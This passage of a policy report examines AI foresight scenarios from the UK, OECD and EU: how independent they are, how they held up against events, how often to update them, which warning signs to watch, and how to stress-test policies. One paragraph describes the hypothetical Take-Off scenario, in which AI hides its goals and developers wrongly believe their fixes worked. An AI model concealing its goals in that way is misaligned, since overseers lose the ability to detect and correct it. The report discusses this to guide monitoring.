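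A foresight unit could use the methods in these six studies, although none of them is a set of scenarios. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, propose testing models in four areas of mental ability and combining the results into one measure of generality. They wanted their approach to stay relevant for about two years, which is realistic for AI, though short for a legal definition.

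The Expert Forum on Frontier AI had a more commercial purpose. The European Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI* invited senior people from European AI developers, investors and industry, and other experts on advanced AI. Anyone interested could send a written statement, but only those who met the entry requirements could attend. The first meeting took place online on 23 April 2026 and was due to last four and a half hours. If 100 people had shared that time equally, each would have had less than three minutes, so the written statements probably mattered a great deal.

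The AI Office summarised the results in July. According to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026), participants' most urgent priorities for the next two years were computing infrastructure and the energy to power it. They also recommended ambitious targets for 2030 and easier access to capital. They may well be right about what Europe needs, but European developers would gain directly from more computing power, and investors from public support for the companies they own. Officials should therefore treat the Forum's advice partly as a statement of what the industry wants.

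The Commission's description of the participants includes researchers and think tanks, but not trade unions, consumer groups or human rights organisations. Civil society has a clearer place in the Advisory Forum, which advises on how to apply the AI Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026) reports that the Commission chose the forum's 174 members from more than 700 applicants in civil society, academia and industry. The forum must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report.

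Members of a third group, the Scientific Panel, may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one, according to the eligibility rules published by Malta's digital authority, MDIA. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel's 60 members in June. The EU thus keeps AI companies off the panel that gives technical advice on enforcement but invites them to help shape its industrial strategy. Each arrangement is sensible on its own, but civil society has its formal seats where the Commission discusses how to apply existing rules, and much less of a presence where it discusses what kind of AI Europe should build.

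### How independent are the exercises of one another?

Besides Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's lead drafter, at least five people link two or more of the UK, OECD and EU exercises.

| Person | OECD paper | UK scenarios | EU work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dexter Docherty | Co-author | Contributor in 2023 | – |
| Nick Jennings | Interviewee | Contributor in 2023 | – |
| José Hernández-Orallo | – | Contributor in 2026 | Joint Research Centre pool |
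| Yoshua Bengio | Interviewee | Chairs a safety report cited in 2026 | Helped write the Code of Practice |
| Jaime Sevilla | Led the study behind its ceiling on training compute | – | Joint Research Centre pool |

Few people understand both advanced AI and public policy, so some overlap is unavoidable. It can also be useful, since someone who has worked on one set of scenarios can warn the next team about mistakes. The overlap includes critics such as Max Negele, who co-wrote one of the pool's studies and, with Juijn, found the AI Office too small for its task.

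The two teams' evidence overlaps even more than the people involved. Epoch AI, Sevilla's organisation, supplied the UK team with figures on chip clusters, training data, the cost of training runs and how far open models lag behind closed ones. Hobbs and colleagues also used Epoch AI's growth rates for model size, data and compute. Both teams relied on METR for the length of tasks that AI can complete. If METR's software tasks overstate AI's progress in ordinary work, both sets of scenarios could be wrong in the same direction.

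Some of the sources also draw on one another. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and received comments on their paper from some of that report's writers. According to a note published with the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the OECD scenarios then contributed to the 2026 edition of the safety report. The UK team cited that edition four months later. A reader who finds the same view in all three documents might count it three times, even though it may have come from a single source.

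A formula from statistics shows how much this matters. If n estimates are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, then

number of independent estimates they are worth = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Three estimates with a correlation of 0.6 carry about as much information as 1.4 independent ones (3 ÷ 2.2). The 0.6 is only an illustration, and scenarios aren't numerical estimates, but the same reasoning applies to them. Another exercise that uses the same data and advisers adds little new information.

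Disagreement between such similar teams is more informative than agreement. For example, some of the OECD's interviewees found a stall in progress plausible, but the UK scenarios don't include one. Since both teams had seen much of the same evidence, they probably differed in how they interpreted it or in what they thought officials needed, and it would be useful for a policymaker to ask which.

### What only the companies know

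A foresight unit that avoided AI companies would be badly informed, because their staff see new models long before anyone else and know which experiments have failed. Erben and colleagues say they based much of their guidance on limited data and informal conversations with people who worked at AI companies, because only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about how it trained models to reason, although several companies had released such models. Readers can't check those conversations because the study doesn't identify the employees or their companies.

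The UK's evidence annex similarly depends on what companies publish. Anthropic is the source for the annex's statement that AI automated 80–90% of a Chinese espionage campaign, and for the finding that people used the company's coding tool to automate work in 79% of conversations. Nobody outside Anthropic has the full records. The figures may be accurate, but the company decides what to measure and when to publish. It also stands to gain if governments believe that its models are powerful and that it is good at catching criminals who misuse them.

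Evidence is the easiest contribution to check for this kind of bias, because a unit can compare a company's claim with chip sales, independent tests or another company's data. Judgements of plausibility are harder to check. If six experts from one company think open models will soon fall behind, they may know something others don't, or they may share their employer's view of its competitors. A unit could ask company staff for their evidence and reasoning, then leave the choice of scenarios to people who don't work for developers. It would lose some technical insight at that stage, but the companies could still correct factual errors in the draft.

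Consulting firms such as McKinsey can collect data from many industries faster than a small government team, but outsiders may be unable to check their workings, as with DSIT's compute model. Academics usually publish their methods, but they can have commercial ties too.

A contributor's main job title may not reveal their other ties. The UK's 2023 list of contributors gave both of Samuel Bowman's posts, at New York University and at Anthropic. If it had given only the first, readers would have taken him for an independent academic. The 2026 list gives just one affiliation per person. Anton Korinek appears under the University of Virginia alone, whereas the 2023 list also gave his role at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Neither list includes shareholdings, consulting work or research grants from AI companies, which could matter as much as an employer.

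## How well the scenarios have held up and whether policy teams use them

A scenario without a probability is harder to fault than a forecast, which can be scored once its date arrives. At most one of five scenarios can come true, so it is no error when the other four do not. The set as a whole can still fail if events go beyond the range it covers, or if they exceed its lowest case and leave officials preparing for a future that is no longer possible.

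It is easiest to see that events have overtaken a scenario when it underestimates AI capability, because capability rarely goes backwards. Once AI can do something that the scenario with the least AI progress by 2030 rules out, that part of the scenario can't come true. Investment, adoption and international cooperation can all fall again, so a scenario that looks wrong about them in 2026 may look right in 2029.

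A set of scenarios can also avoid being proved wrong by covering almost every outcome. Hobbs and colleagues count as plausible anything from AI that plateaus at roughly its 2025 level to AI that broadly surpasses people. AI is unlikely to exceed that range by 2030, so events up to then can test only the lower end.

### The UK's 2023 scenarios against events

AI Disappoints had the least capable AI of any scenario in the UK's first set, and members of the public who discussed the set liked it best. It describes a 2030 in which AI still struggles with complex reasoning and usually needs close supervision, and only organisations that have overcome practical obstacles use even semi-autonomous agents. AI had passed that level of capability by early 2026, about four years before 2030. The Government Office for Science described that year's systems as increasingly autonomous agents that plan and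 carry out long tasks, and METR's figure of 12 hours for software work doesn't fit an AI that struggles with tasks that take several steps.

Other parts of the scenario are still possible. Only about one in four UK firms uses AI, and in those firms fewer than a third of employees use it. An official who worries about paying for AI that staff never use can keep that part of the scenario and drop the assumption that the technology is weak.

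For each 2023 scenario, the Government Office for Science also listed "key turning points in 2025" that would lead towards it. The table compares one turning point from each scenario with what happened.

| 2023 scenario | Turning point in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Investors pull out of AI and cause a brief financial crisis | The largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025 |
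| AI "Wild West" | Companies from authoritarian states sell cheap, capable AI worldwide | China's DeepSeek released a cheap, capable model in January |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | A breakthrough in model design ends doubts about scaling | Training models to reason brought large gains, but this was a new way to train models more than a new design |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Data centre shortages push developers towards narrow, specialised systems | General-purpose models kept improving and took on longer tasks |
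| Unpredictable Advanced AI | A conflict disrupts the supply of advanced chips | The supply of AI chips kept growing |

That is one clear hit, one partial hit and three misses. A miss doesn't rule out the scenario, because the world could reach the same situation in 2030 by another route. For example, open-source developers could still make a surprise breakthrough without a chip shortage. Misses do show which routes have closed, but the office didn't return to the turning points in 2026. In its annex on the two sets, it explains how the new scenarios differ from the old ones but doesn't check the old ones against events.

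The Government Office for Science made some of the changes in that annex in response to events. It replaced AI Disappoints with Slow Burn partly because AI is now "unlikely to conclusively disappoint". Other changes correct faults that were there from the start. The office raised adoption from 3 to 5 in the scenario about mass job losses because many firms would have to use AI before it could replace so many workers, a problem that a careful reader could have spotted in 2023.

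The largest change is in the lowest scenario, and the capability scores don't show it. The old version, AI Disappoints, and the new one, Slow Burn, both score 1, but in AI Disappoints, AI makes mistakes whenever accuracy matters, while in Slow Burn it outperforms experts at software engineering.

The office's plainest expectations have held up better than its scenarios. In 2023 it listed separately several developments that it thought would shape most futures: models would become more capable, a few companies would stay at or near the frontier, and AI would make existing harms worse. It also reported that industry experts expected the next models to use about ten times as much training compute. Grok 4 used well over that amount, and the other expectations have held up too. They were fairly safe predictions, but they were the closest thing in the report to forecasts.

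### The OECD's lowest case

AI overtook the OECD's lowest scenario, Progress Stalls, even sooner. The scenario assumes that the length of tasks AI can complete will double only once more, reaching about 4 hours for software in 2030 at a 50% success rate. METR's figure for February 2026, the month Hobbs and colleagues published, was already 12 hours.

The faster scenarios were also too slow. The table shows how long it would take, under each scenario's growth rule, to get from GPT-5's 137 minutes, the OECD's starting point, to 12 hours.

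| Path | Months from 137 minutes to 12 hours |
|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Never gets there |
| Progress Slows | 21 |
| Progress Continues | 17 |
| Progress Accelerates | 15 to 16 |
| METR's measurements | About 6 |

The seven-month doubling time that all the OECD's growing scenarios start from was probably already out of date. Six months is a short test, and one unusually good model can put the record ahead of its trend for a while. But a single release is unlikely to explain the gap, because METR's figures had been doubling about every three months for nearly two years.

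This result covers only software. Progress Stalls also limits AI to 3-minute tasks on a computer, 4-minute tasks on websites and 3 hours of driving without human help, and progress in those areas may have been slower. AI could still stall at a higher level. Applying the OECD's own rule to the newer figure would update the scenario to a plateau at 24 hours.

### The slowest UK trajectory and a new proof

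The UK's 2026 scenarios start from a higher level of AI capability, but part of the slowest one no longer held within four months. In that scenario, AI in 2030 supports many scientific advances but remains limited at producing novel insights. The lowest level of the office's capability scale describes AI that "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs".

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science. The conjecture is about problems such as splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Computers can quickly find fairly good answers to many of these problems, but the conjecture implies that finding even slightly better ones is as hard as solving a huge family of problems with no known fast method. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson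 reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. OpenAI also settled another long-standing question by proving that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory.

In mathematics, AI in 2026 has already passed the Government Office for Science's slowest trajectory for 2030. That trajectory has AI outperforming experts wherever a computer can check the answer, which could be read to include proofs, but the examples given are software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation. Mathematics first appears in the middle trajectory, where AI also contributes important insights to science. AI has since produced a new construction that experts had missed for years, which is a novel insight in any ordinary sense.

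The proof doesn't show whether the rest of the trajectory is accurate. According to the office, AI in 2030 would still be poor at open-ended tasks, sensitive judgements and keeping skills it learns after release. It would speed up AI research without fully automating it, and robots would mostly do repetitive work in places such as factories. A model that can prove a theorem could still fail to retain a new skill. One test would be to teach a model a housing office's new procedure and check two weeks later whether it can still follow it without notes.

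A housing department can still learn something from the slowest trajectory, because its work depends on local knowledge and judgement. A research funder should revise that trajectory before using it, because the funder's plans for grants, reviewers and young mathematicians depend on who will produce the new ideas.

### What late publication costs

The UK's first scenarios are dated January 2024, but the government published them in April 2025. Over those 15 months, the length of software tasks that AI could complete grew about fourfold if it doubled every seven months, or 32-fold if it doubled every three.

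The delay also spoiled parts of the report that depended on dates. By the time outsiders could read about the turning points for 2025, a third of the year was over and DeepSeek's release was three months old. The planning template had columns for "now", "next year", 2025, 2027 and 2030, so anyone who used it on publication found next year listed before 2025, the current year. The Government Office for Science had hoped that businesses and local authorities would use the scenarios too, but they lost more than a fifth of the time between January 2024 and the start of 2030 to the delay.

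Faster publication would help, but the OECD published only about four months after its last evidence, and its lowest case was still out of date. A unit also needs to decide how often to update its scenarios. The table shows how much the length of software tasks AI can complete would grow between editions.

| Time between updates | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 2 times |
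| 6 months | 1.8 times | 4 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 16 times |
| 29 months, the gap between the UK's two sets | 18 times | about 800 times |

Rewriting everything each quarter would be impractical. The 2026 edition required expert workshops, peer review and an entirely new evidence base, and departments have to redo their own versions each time the scenarios are rewritten. A unit could instead update the main measurements every quarter and rewrite the scenarios once a year. It could also publish a short correction whenever AI overtakes the slowest trajectory. In October 2026, one page would have been enough to tell departments that this trajectory no longer held for mathematics.

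### Choosing warning signs

Officials can use updates to see what has changed, and warning signs to see which scenario is getting closer. The Government Office for Science asks readers to work out what to measure but doesn't supply a list, and it dropped the turning points from the new edition. The main dated events in the five scenarios come late. Markets fall and progress slows in 2028 or after, and the big jumps in capability come in 2029. Until then the scenarios look much alike, and a department that waited for the dated events would have a year or two left to act.

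Officials can find earlier signs in the details of the stories.

| What to measure | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Share of firms that have integrated AI into their work | A small share fits Slow Burn, about half fits Augmented Growth and a majority fits Transformation Economy |
| How far open models lag behind the best private ones | A narrow gap fits Open Frontier; 18 months fits Transformation Economy |
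| Hiring of entry-level staff | A collapse in many sectors fits Transformation Economy or Take-Off |
| Who gets the best models first | Early access for the US government, with allies waiting months, fits Take-Off |

These signs work only if officials agree on definitions beforehand. One in four UK firms uses AI, which is more than a "small proportion", but a firm where a few people use a chatbot hasn't integrated AI into its work. Without an agreed definition, officials could read that figure as evidence for either Slow Burn or Open Frontier.

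Take-Off, the most dangerous scenario, is also the hardest to watch for because the AI hides its goals. Incidents seem isolated, and developers believe their fixes have worked. The number of reported incidents could stay low while the danger grew. It would be safer to track the conditions that make such a future possible, such as how much AI research is done by AI, whether people can still follow the AI's reasoning, and how many critical systems it controls.

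### One policy in two scenarios

Backcasting is one of three exercises the office recommends. A team describes the future it wants and works backwards to find what has to happen first. A department can invent a whole preferred future or choose outcomes it could achieve within each published scenario. Most departments will get more from choosing outcomes, because they can't control how capable AI becomes.

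In a stress test, the team takes a policy through each scenario and asks what would help or hinder it, whether people in 2030 would call it a success, who would gain or lose, and what the team should change now. A shock test adds a sudden event, which may be the failure of a policy everyone trusted, a break in a trend, or something else unexpected. One example from 2023 is a hypothetical security breach that gives the public unrestricted access to a leading company's models.

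Suppose a ministry plans to retrain 100,000 displaced office workers to supervise AI systems, at £10,000 each. It tests the plan in two scenarios with the same level of AI capability, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and AI oversight creates many new jobs. In Transformation Economy, companies let AI run whole projects, and people overrule it less and less. Only half of displaced workers find new jobs, mostly in work that needs physical skill or human contact.

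The ministry compares its plan with a course in care and construction. In the table, the 50% employment rate comes from the scenario and the other rates are invented.

| | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy |
|---|---|---|
| Find work without a course | 60% | 50% |
| Find work after the AI supervision course | 75% | 53% |
| Cost per extra job, AI supervision | £67,000 | £333,000 |
| Find work after the care and construction course | 68% | 62% |
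| Cost per extra job, care and construction | £125,000 | £83,000 |

The original plan is the better choice in Augmented Growth but very expensive in Transformation Economy. The alternative, care and construction, is never the cheapest possible programme, but its worst result costs less than half as much as the original plan's worst. A ministry that wanted to avoid a disaster would choose the alternative. It could also open both courses and move places towards the one whose graduates were finding jobs.

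If the ministry is willing to use a probability, it can calculate which course creates more jobs on average. If p is the chance of Transformation Economy, and Augmented Growth is the only alternative, the supervision course creates 15 − 12p extra jobs for every 100 trainees and the other course creates 8 + 4p. These are equal when p is about 44%, so the ministry only needs to judge whether mass displacement is more or less likely than that.

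In a shock test of the same policy, the ministry might ask what would happen to the construction course if robots could do the work by 2029. In backcasting, it might start from a goal that nine in ten displaced workers find a job within a year, then work backwards to the steps needed to reach it. If colleges need two years to hire and train teachers, the ministry would have to fund them by 2028 for the colleges to be ready by 2030.

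### How the health department used the scenarios

The one detailed example of use comes from the Department of Health and Social Care, whose staff adapted the UK scenarios to test current strategies, find points of failure and identify actions that would work in several futures. They treated high AI capability as certain because they thought the main question for health and care was how the UK would use, govern and profit from advanced AI.

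The staff then adapted the other uncertainties to their own field. For adoption, they asked whether the health system would build its own abilities or become locked into one supplier's platform. For global cooperation, they asked in part whether the UK would build its AI or buy it. They kept the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios, extended each further into the future, and looked at its effects on the health system, social care, patients, staff and equality.

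After asking people about the results, the interviewers anonymised the transcripts, labelled passages by topic to compare answers, and used the common themes to refine the scenarios. This is a sound way to find out whether the scenarios are believable and what they leave out, but it can't show whether the department's strategies improved.

Dropping the two slower scenarios saved work but removed some problems that hospitals are likely to face. In Slow Burn, public opposition discourages the use of AI in healthcare. The cyberattacks in Open Frontier could hit a hospital even if its own AI was mediocre. AI's progress in mathematics makes the department's assumption that AI will be highly capable more believable, but nurses and patients may still not use it.

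The published case names no decision that the exercise changed, and it doesn't list the failures the staff found or the actions that worked in all three futures. Timing may explain part of this. Augmented Growth wasn't in the 2023 set, so the department must have worked with the new scenarios shortly before or while the office was finishing its report, and few policies change that quickly. A follow-up a year later would be more informative, especially if it included plans the department had dropped.

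### Do the exercises improve decisions?

The Government Office for Science reports that departments have used the scenarios widely and that they are in "regular demand". This is evidence that officials find them worth their time. But officials may value a workshop because it helps them understand AI or meet colleagues, even if it doesn't change their policy.

To show that a scenario exercise affected policy, a team would need to write down its preferred option beforehand, then record what it changed and which scenario prompted the change. Without the earlier record, a team could use a scenario to justify a choice it had already made, as may have happened with the projection behind the government's twentyfold computing target. Even a good record wouldn't prove that the scenarios caused the change, because any two days of careful discussion might have had the same effect.

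A foresight unit could run an experiment to separate the effect of its scenarios from the effect of discussing the problem. It would give the same policy problem to two randomly chosen groups of officials. One group would use the scenarios, and the other would spend the same time discussing an ordinary evidence briefing. Reviewers who didn't know which group had written which plan would then score the plans. To have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate effect of half a standard deviation, the unit would need about 64 plans from each group, or about 400 for a small effect of a fifth of a standard deviation. One department's workshop is far too small for this, but the unit could combine results from many workshops if they all used the same problem and scoring method.

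Reviewers would still be judging how sensible a plan looked, years before anyone knew whether it had worked. Forecasts have an advantage here because people can score them against events. A common measure is the Brier score:

score = (probability given − outcome)²

Each forecast's score is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose an expert in January 2024 had given a 20% chance to an AI investment bust in 2025. The score would be 0.04, because the bust didn't happen. An expert who said 60% would score 0.36, and one who always said 50% would score 0.25 on every question. After enough questions, the office would know whose judgement to trust when choosing its next scenarios.

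Asking enough questions is difficult, because a unit would need dozens to tell good forecasters from lucky ones. If a forecaster gives ten independent events a 70% chance each, about seven should happen, but five or nine would be unsurprising even if 70% was the right probability for each. Many of the questions would also have to resolve within a year or two, which favours near-term events over the state of the world in 2030.

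Forecasts also cover only the questions someone thought to ask. A panel in 2023 might have predicted benchmark scores well but never considered an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The retraining example depends on a long chain of conditions, including who adopts AI, which jobs disappear and what new work appears, and a single probability would hide most of them. Scenarios are better at showing officials these conditions.

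The two methods can share much of their work. The 2023 turning points needed only precise wording and a probability to become forecast questions. If the office attached ten dated questions to each scenario and asked the same experts to answer them every six months, it would have 50 questions to score. Departments could keep using the scenarios for stress tests and would see early which scenarios had stopped matching events.
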